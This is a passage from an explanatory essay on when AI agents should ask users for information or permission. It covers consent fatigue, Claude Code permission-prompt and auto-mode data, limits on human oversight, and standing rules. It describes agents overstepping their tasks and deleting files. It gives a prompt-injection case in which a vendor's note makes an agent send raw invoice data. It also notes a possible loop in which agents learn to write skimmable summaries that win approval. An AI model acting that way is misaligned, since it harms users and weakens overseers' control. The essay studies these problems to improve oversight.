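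The comparison with confidence thresholds is more convincing. In one example from Dong and colleagues, a 90 percent threshold would have made the agent ask 17 questions about an animal it had already guessed correctly after eight. With a patient, the same threshold would have stopped the agent after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent went on to 13 and changed its answer. The threshold was too strict for the game and too lax for the diagnosis. Likewise, on the wedding trip, an agent that asks whenever it is less than 90 percent sure would ask about the seat row but buy the non-refundable fare without asking, when it should do the opposite.

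### When waiting is better than either

Besides acting or asking now, an agent can wait until it knows more. Suppose a family has a 10 percent chance of cancelling a trip because a relative is ill, and will know by Friday. If the agent buys the fare today, the family pays $1,600 whether or not it travels. If the agent waits and the fare rises by $100, the family has a 90 percent chance of paying $1,700, or $1,530 on average. Waiting saves an average of $70, even though the family will very probably travel.

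The saving exists only because the purchase is irreversible. If the airline gave full refunds at the same price, the agent could buy today and cancel on Friday. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on environmental decisions in 1974 and by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on investment in 1994. So an agent should need a stronger case for an irreversible act than a one-time comparison of expected costs suggests.

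Waiting can also cost money. If the fare would rise by $200, the average cost of waiting would be $1,620, and the agent should buy today if the family has agreed to the terms. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) formalises this by comparing the gain from waiting and adapting with the value of the best opportunity that would expire in the meantime.

An agent can often get the information it needs by changing the order of its steps. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight first and then found that no suitable seat was available, which left the traveller without a flight. They could have checked for seats first without interrupting the traveller. If there were none, they could then have asked whether to keep the original flight.

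### When does an answer come too late?

On a long task, an agent may discover what it needs to ask only after it has done a lot of work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent gets it. They used 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks. Each version left out the goal, an input such as where to find the data, a constraint, or background context. The researchers supplied the missing information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, rather than letting the agents ask for it. They also ran each task with complete instructions and with the information missing throughout, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

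The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts:

| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools), goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work), goal | 12% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
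| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code), goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did nearly as well as those that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit of learning it was gone by 30 percent of the way through the task. Delay mattered less for missing inputs, partly because agents could look for the data themselves.

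The results in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the conclusion in its abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On the code repairs, agents given any of the four kinds of information 90 percent of the way through still did better than agents never given it. On the office tasks, when agents learned the goal made no visible difference, perhaps because they usually failed even with full instructions. The samples are also small, with 18 to 65 combinations of task and model per table row, which may be why some agents told late did better than agents told at the start.

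The explanation Gulati and colleagues give is more convincing than the claim. They call the share of an agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact its commitment, C(t), and argue that

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If 60 percent of the work depended on the missing fact, a late answer can be worth at most 40 percent of an early one. In one task, the user wanted data in CSV, a spreadsheet format, but the three models assumed JSON. When they were told 10 percent of the way through the task, they produced CSV from the beginning. When they were told at 50 percent, two of them had to throw away three to five steps. By 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

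In a separate test of 300 sessions, the agents could choose when to ask questions, and their instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, starting at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer tasks (3 percent versus 11 percent), though this may reflect a difference in ability.

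For the wedding trip, this suggests that the agent should ask who is travelling before it searches for flights, since every later step depends on the answer. It can't ask about the refund terms until it has found the fare, but asking this late does little harm as long as it asks before paying.

### One person, many agents

An agent that needs a fact from its user can keep working while it waits for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who supervises several agents, each missing one fact. In each period, an agent can search its records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, even while it has a question pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. The model penalizes searches, interruptions, answers and delays.

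Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21 percent chance, and after four failures, about 4 percent. In an example with these numbers, an agent whose question is already waiting should keep searching until it has failed five times.

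Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask its question right away than an idle one. An idle agent should often search for the answer first, because it would otherwise do nothing while it waited for a reply. A busy agent can ask at once and do its other work while it waits, whereas searching would delay that work. In one of their examples, adding a single unit of work makes the agent ask immediately, and the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can also lead them to ask more, while lowering the total burden. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

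The agents also compete for that time, so no agent can tell how urgent its question is from its own task alone. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent may find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

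Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07 percent higher than that of the best possible policy, and 18 to 31 percent lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Most of that reduction came from deciding sensibly when to search. The policy's cost was only 1.1 percent lower than that of a policy that did this but ignored the competition between agents, although the difference grew to 12.1 percent with 48 tasks.

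They also tested the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. When searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2 percent compared with ignoring the other agents if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2 percent figure comes from ten sets of tasks with widely varying results. In the model, answers are always correct and an agent never acts on a guess, so it can show when an agent should ask for a fact it must have, but not whether a good guess would be enough.

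### Whose costs, and whose permission?

The user bears the costs in these formulas, but the agent has to estimate them. Sometimes a rough guess is enough. If the agent is 90 percent sure about the fare and a question costs $5, it should ask if a mistake would cost more than $50. Its estimate of $600 could be twelve times too high without changing the decision. The seat row leaves less room for error. The agent should ask if a wrong seat would cost the user more than $25, which it easily might for someone with a bad knee.

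An agent may also weigh interruptions and mistakes differently from its user, for example because its developer earns a commission on completed sales. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies when to delegate to an AI system whose knowledge and values are uncertain. It proves that preferring the system's choice in every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement with its values. Delegating one kind of decision can be reasonable with much less agreement if the system is better informed. A user could therefore let an agent decide when to ask about seats but not when to ask about payments. LookOut's users could correct such differences more directly by entering their own values or setting the thresholds themselves.

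Better estimates don't help when the agent lacks permission. Pochampally describes a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can move an image thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that the user wouldn't mind a permanent deletion, and a mistake would cost $20. The expected loss is two cents, so under the rule the agent shouldn't ask. If the agent were certain, asking would have no information value, because no answer could change its estimate of the best act, but the user still wouldn't have authorised a permanent deletion.

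One reply is to count acting without authority as a cost. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to choose among asking, searching, reversible acts and irreversible acts by their expected utility, and accounts for the probability of an irreversible act without the required authorisation. The simple rule could include a charge c_u for acting without permission, so that the agent asks when (1 − p) × c_w + c_u > c_a. With a charge of $20, the agent would ask before deleting the thumbnail.

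This keeps everything in one calculation, but it lets the agent exceed the user's limit whenever the expected gain is larger than the charge. In the earlier case of the $3,200 seats, which exceed the family's limit, an agent that can't reach anyone will buy them despite the $20 charge if it estimates that they are worth $300 more to the family than they cost. A larger charge only raises the gain the agent must expect, and the agent estimates that gain itself. Only an infinite charge would rule out every such purchase, and the agent couldn't weigh an infinite charge against other costs.

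*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead treats authorisation as a hard constraint. The agent keeps a record of what the user has permitted and chooses the best action within it. Only verified consent can extend that record. The agent may still ask for permission, which can be valuable because a yes adds to what it may do. If there is a 70 percent chance that the family would approve the $3,200 trip, and approval would be worth $300 to them, asking is worth $210. At 99 percent, it is worth $297. Greater confidence makes a permission question more worthwhile, because the agent needs a yes and is more likely to get one, whereas greater confidence in the answer to an information question is a reason not to ask it.

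Tang and colleagues also rule out any outside action for which authorisation is unknown. Taken literally, this would bring back most of the trivial questions, because nobody will have recorded that the agent may choose a seat row. The agent still has to rely on implied authority for such choices. It can avoid the problem with the thumbnail by moving the file to the Trash, which is clearly part of cleaning up and does nearly everything a permanent deletion would.

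## What happens when users are asked too often?

Users read each request less carefully as requests accumulate, an effect called consent fatigue. A fatigued user still answers, usually with a yes, so the agent gets permission for something the user hasn't thought about. The rule from decision theory doesn't account for this, because it applies the same penalty to the two-hundredth question as to the first.

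### When consent becomes a habit

Medical ethicists described this problem before agents existed. Ploug and Holm, in *Informed consent and routinisation* (2013), call consent routinised when a person gives or refuses it as "an unreflective, habitual act." The usual tests of consent are whether the patient was informed, competent and free from pressure. Ploug and Holm argue that consent can pass all of them and still not protect the patient. A request for consent is supposed to make patients stop and compare the treatment with their own plans and values, and patients who agree out of habit skip that step. (Ploug and Holm use "consent fatigue" for something nearly opposite, when people asked too often stop consenting.)

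They distinguish two forms of the habit. A patient with a chronic illness may agree without thinking to the same routine blood test each time, which probably does little harm. A pregnant woman may carry the habit from one antenatal blood test to another, although the tests look for different things. The second form is the greater danger for an agent's user, who may approve thirty commands that only read files and then, out of habit, approve one that deletes them.

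Ploug and Holm surveyed 1,372 Danish internet users to see whether routinisation happens. Sixty percent did not read the conditions of use for at least two of six common kinds of service, such as banking and shopping, and 10 percent did not read them for any of the six. Many who skipped them said they had to read such texts too often or that the texts were all the same. Ploug and Holm recruited mainly through Facebook, so the survey doesn't show how common the habit is among Danes in general. Some respondents skipped the text because they trusted the provider or saw little risk, so skipping it isn't always thoughtless.

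*Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* discusses a shared electronic record of patients' medicines and treats routinisation as a reason to ask for consent less often. If constant requests make people agree without reflecting, asking every time defeats the purpose.

According to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), more than 60 percent of popular European websites displayed cookie notices after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Users quickly tired of them, and some installed browser extensions to block them. An earlier experiment, *Trained to accept?*, tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked like a software licence, and less readily when the button text made clear that they had a choice. They had probably learned to click from years of licences that they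 could only accept.

But people do heed some interruptions. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Design also affects whether users heed a warning. When Google later redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 percent.

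One likely reason for the difference is that most people rarely see a malware warning and lose only one page by turning back. Cookie notices appear on site after site, and each one blocks the content readers came for. An agent's permission prompts are more like cookie notices.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

The most detailed figures on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

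The 97 percent figure doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. If users wanted 97 of every 100 commands, an attentive user would approve 97, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans may be a sign of inattention, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

Experienced users' behaviour is also ambiguous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic data in which new users let about 20 percent of sessions run without individual approvals, while experienced users let more than 40 percent do so. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some may have stopped approving each step because they preferred to watch and intervene.

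To tell whether people approve requests out of habit or because the requests are sensible, researchers have to include one that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

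Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the dangerous command. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which reviews the agent's actions automatically in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, however long the session had lasted.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The check missed 116 commands in all, so adding a human reviewer after it would have caught about 5 percent of them.

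The experiment shows that people can miss an obvious danger, but it probably exaggerates how often they would miss one at work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files or projects at risk, so they may have seen little reason to protect it. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may have more than one cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when each tester would see the dangerous command, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that stops less often can do more work for its customers.

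Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Flagged sessions are also a poor guide to ordinary ones.

Developers gave a more favourable account of themselves in a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Of 107 respondents, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent approved by default. Yet 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Both findings could be true, because developers may be more careful with their own work than with a test machine. They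 may also overestimate how careful they are. Fatigue may matter less when there are few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which simulated a day of only 18 actions, people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that exceeded the task, compared with 53.9 percent under automated review.

Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. An agent that asks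 about everything can therefore end up less supervised than one that asks only about deletions.

In mid-August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main subscription plans, so the agent no longer asks by default before each change. Auto mode lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes asking for manual approval. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

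A check like this can recognise danger more reliably than permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Automated checks can spare users the routine prompts, but the agent still has to ask about the rest.

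### What is a tired user's answer worth?

The basic cost rule, to ask when (1 − p) × c_w > c_a, assumes that the user will catch every mistake. If the user catches a wrong act only with probability r, asking prevents only that share of the expected loss, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × r × c_w > c_a.

A tired user makes mistakes mostly by approving whatever the agent proposes. The earlier correction for fallible users covered a different mistake, in which the user might replace a good choice with a bad one.

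Asking about the non-refundable fare costs $5, and the expected loss is $60, so the question is worth asking only if r, the share of mistakes the user catches, exceeds 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.083. If the user catches 17 percent of mistakes, the question saves $10.20 on average, which is more than it costs. If the user catches 5 percent, it saves only $3. The calculation is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from testers reading computer commands, and a family reading about its own flights would probably notice far more.

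Even when r is low, the agent isn't authorised to buy the ticket. It should improve the question or wait until somebody has time to read it.

Each question also lowers r for the next one. Suppose r falls linearly from 17 to 5 percent over 50 prompts, or by 0.24 percentage points per prompt. The fare question would then be worth asking after 30 earlier prompts but not after 40. The drop in r matters more for more important decisions. If an agent will later need approval for a change with an expected loss of $5,000, each earlier prompt reduces the value of that review by 0.0024 × $5,000 = $12, more than twice the $5 that the interruption itself costs.

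An agent that considers one question at a time overlooks how each question reduces the attention the user has for later ones. Asking about a seat row might be reasonable if it were the only question of the day, but not if the agent expects to ask about passport numbers an hour later. So c_a should include this loss of attention, and it should be higher when a serious decision is still to come.

### Can more questions make an agent less safe?

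If a user's attention falls quickly enough as questions increase, asking more of them can result in the user missing more mistakes than the extra questions help catch. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, 10 of them harmful. If it asks about all 100 and its tired user catches 40 percent of the harmful ones, the user stops four. If it asks about only 50, including nine of the harmful ones, and the less tired user catches 70 percent of those, the user stops about six. The benefit depends on how well the agent chooses its questions. If those 50 included only five of the harmful actions, the user would stop three or four, no more than if the agent had asked about all 100.

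Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them ambiguous or disguised. A program gave each a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those above a threshold. Turan then lowered the threshold step by step, so that the simulated reviewer had to check more actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C, and after that its reliability falls with the number of reviews, ℓ:

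r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but catches only 60 percent of dangerous actions by the 45th and 20 percent from the 65th onwards. The table compares the safest escalation rate for each capacity with escalating everything.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
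|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety peaks before the agent escalates everything. However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of real people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although a real one could take a break.

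The best rates are still high, partly because Turan chose hard cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing either approval or a block. Far fewer of the actions involved in booking a trip would need either, so 64 percent is no guide to how often a booking agent should ask. But the table does show that a developer can't assume an agent becomes safer whenever it asks more.

### Does supervising agents wear people down?

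Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents harm both the attention and the skill of the people who review their work, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Rest can restore a tired reviewer's attention but not a lost skill. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. When a machine does most of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, which leaves them least prepared for the rare emergency when they must step in.

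Mitchell and colleagues think that agents make this worse in several ways. Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming their own view. After enough routine approvals, they judge quickly by rules of thumb and find it hard to switch to careful thinking when an unusual request appears.

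Asking too often could also make the agent worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, quick approvals from tired users reward whatever the agent did to get them. Over time the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve, which would make its users even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

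The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for fatigue within a session. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, people's own accounts, and early studies of tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a plan that is still changing. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

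They propose remedies for developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers can add friction at important moments, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or by asking which assumption an approval rests on. They can also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, and have software check anything that doesn't need human judgement. Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and give reviewers who miss one a break or more training.

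Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that several of these remedies have drawbacks. Tracking how carefully employees review is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may dislike systems that slow them down. Friction also makes each question take more effort to answer, so an agent that adds it to every request will tire its user sooner. A family booking a trip can't rotate its reviewers or work in shifts. For an individual user, the most useful remedies reduce the number of requests and make the remaining ones easier to judge.

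### A request that someone can answer

Even an alert user can't catch a mistake that isn't visible in the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to uninformative prompts, which showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

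*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to give users better information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this step has no reason to object.

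Eighty volunteers each reviewed twelve requests, half of which would have violated the user's restrictions. Hossain and colleagues divided them into four groups of 20, each with a different version of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
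| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

According to the statement on the fourth screen of the invoice example, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation, so the user had to compare it with the restriction, which was quoted exactly on the same screen. Users could also open and check the records behind the statement.

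Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts at all. The fourth screen's advantage over the third is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the difference in unsafe approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points in favour of the summary to 4 points against it. Neither screen did better than the other when the violation depended on several linked steps. Participants also saw far more bad requests than users normally would, which probably kept them alert. Even those shown the shortest description caught 45 percent of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

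Better requests take longer to read, but they can be worth the extra time. If the rates from this experiment applied to the $60 expected loss on the fare, a short description would save 0.45 × $60 = $27, and the fullest screen would save 0.758 × $60, or about $45. The family would need 17 more seconds to save the extra $18. That is worthwhile for one question about a fare, though it would not be for forty questions about file names.

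An agent can give this much detail only if it asks rarely, which is a reason to ask about the plan rather than each step. A plan lets the user compare the options and see the total cost, and the 39 percent rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people object to plans when they disagree. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the acts it describes and the ordinary steps needed to carry them out.

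In a good request, the agent states what it will do, what else it could do, and what the user won't be able to undo. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible, and letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. A family that turns down a non-refundable fare may object to that flight or to all non-refundable tickets, and they need a way to say which.

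For the wedding trip, everything that still needs the family's answer could fit into one message before the agent pays:

"I've found flights for all four of you, leaving at 2 pm on Saturday. They cost $1,600 with no refund if you cancel, or $2,000 with a full refund. Seats and bags add $480 either way, so both totals are under your $3,000 limit. Which fare would you like, or should I look for another day? I won't buy anything until you reply."

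The family has to choose a fare to answer this message, so a reflexive "yes" isn't enough. Whoever replies has to read at least as far as the two prices, and the word "Saturday" comes before them. If the family picks the $1,600 fare and the airline then sells out of it, their answer doesn't cover a more expensive ticket from the reseller, so the agent has to ask again.

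## Can users and developers settle in advance what will be asked?

The family could avoid the agent's next question by telling it now that it may always buy non-refundable fares under $200, or that it must never give their passport numbers to a reseller. Each would be a standing rule, a permission or prohibition set in advance for a whole class of actions. Developers write standing rules too, for example to stop an agent from uploading private files to a public website. A good set of rules would spare users most questions without letting the agent exceed its authority. But whoever writes a rule has to decide about cases they have not seen. Medical researchers who store blood and tissue for future studies have the same problem.

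### Consent to studies that nobody has planned yet

A biobank holds samples and health data that researchers may use for decades, so donors can't know at the start what the studies will be. *‘It is an entrustment’* compares the main forms of consent. Specific consent covers one defined study and rules out any research the donor could not foresee at the time. Blanket consent places no limits on later use. Broad consent allows future research of any kind, but only under appropriate governance. US federal rules have included broad consent since January 2019. A usual condition of broad consent, according to *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, is that an independent ethics committee reviews any later study.

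*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) proposed keeping in touch with donors through a personalised digital interface. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* explains that donors can use it to agree to new studies as they come up, change earlier permissions or pause their involvement. This gives them more control, but donors who decide case by case may again face the frequent requests that lead people to agree out of habit.

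Ploug and Holm, who described that habit, proposed meta consent as a solution. People first choose which kinds of decision they want to be asked about. For each type of data or research, they can choose to be asked about every project (specific consent), agree to broad categories of research, agree to everything or refuse everything. They can change these choices at any time and get regular reminders to review them.

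In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) tried this with a phone app that 221 Danish adults completed. The table shows some of the participants' choices.

| Type of research | Never allow | Ask every time | Ask rarely | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private, non-commercial | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
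| Private, commercial | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

Few people refused any kind of research outright. About twice as many people wanted to be asked about every commercial project as wanted to be asked about every public one. The median user finished in under four and a half minutes. The app also showed people an estimate of how many future requests their choices would produce.

Only 22 percent of the people invited took part. Ploug and Holm relied on participants' own reports that they understood the choices, and didn't follow up with real requests. The study therefore shows that people can express preferences about when to be consulted, but not that they would keep to those preferences when a request arrived.

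### When is permission in advance valid?

*Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* cites Manson's objection that meta consent still leaves people agreeing to uses they can't foresee. Ploug and Holm answer this kind of objection by saying that general information about future research can be enough for many people, and that anyone who wants more can choose specific consent.

For an agent, the strength of that answer depends on how the user defines the class. Someone who lets an agent spend up to $40 a week on groceries knows the most it can cost, even without knowing what the agent will buy. Someone who lets it "use my email to help with travel" has set no such limit, because the phrase could cover both finding a hotel confirmation and writing to the wedding's host. The Restatement places a similar limit on advance consent to conflicts of interest. So an advance permission should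 cover a bounded class of acts, and the user should be able to foresee the kinds of consequences they may have, including the worst plausible one.

The user must also be able to withdraw the permission. Withdrawal only affects later acts, so it protects the user much less when an act is irreversible. A family can cancel a weekly grocery order after one bad delivery, but it can't take back passport numbers that the agent has given to a reseller. Permissions for irreversible acts should therefore be narrower than those for reversible ones.

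A valid permission can stop being valid when circumstances change. According to *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen*, broad consent for a biobank lasts only while the biobank's administrative framework stays in place and new research doesn't change its overall aims or governance. An agent's permissions can also lose their basis. The developer might connect the agent to new services, so that "send information" covers far more than it did when the user agreed to it. A shop that the user approved might change owners, or the user's life and preferences might change. An agent can guard against this by recording when and for what purpose the user gave each permission, and by asking again when the purpose no longer fits.

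Many systems make permissions hard to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission, two of them only between sessions. Two others treated a user's decision on one action as a new rule and offered no way to prevent or reverse this. Commercial products did better but not consistently. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they could not use the app to withdraw the agent's access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them.

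### An experiment with user-written rules

Yan tested whether standing rules protect people. In August 2026, 113 participants in the United States who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant for one day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

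Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approval of each action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A language model had decided beforehand to let eight actions run and refer ten to the user. All seven overreaching actions were among those ten. This group had 44 people.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, 35 people chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, ran automatically.

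People with standing rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 59.6 percent for those who approved each action and 53.9 percent for those with automated review. After adjusting for the action and its position in the sequence, Yan found that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Task completion remained high in all three groups.

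Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to requests, of which participants approved 133. Participants had therefore approved by hand 90 percent of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

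People with standing rules were also more likely to approve the assistant's requests. The table gives the share each group approved.

| Action beyond the task | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
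| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

### Preference and commitment

Yan distinguishes expressing a preference from committing to a rule. Someone who chooses "ask" has expressed a preference for judging each case but has settled nothing in advance, so choosing "ask" protects them only as well as their later judgement does.

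The difference is clearest for private information. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting any assigned task. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", but 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If those 23 had chosen "never", 116 overreaching actions would have gone ahead instead of 148. But they couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and a person might well want an assistant to look up an address in a private message one day.

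In the other three categories, any firm rule would have been wrong some of the time. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport, and "always allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Participants had judged two examples in each category before the day began. When their two answers differed, they then wrote "ask" as the rule in 53 of 66 cases. Many apparently chose "ask" because the category was too broad for one answer.

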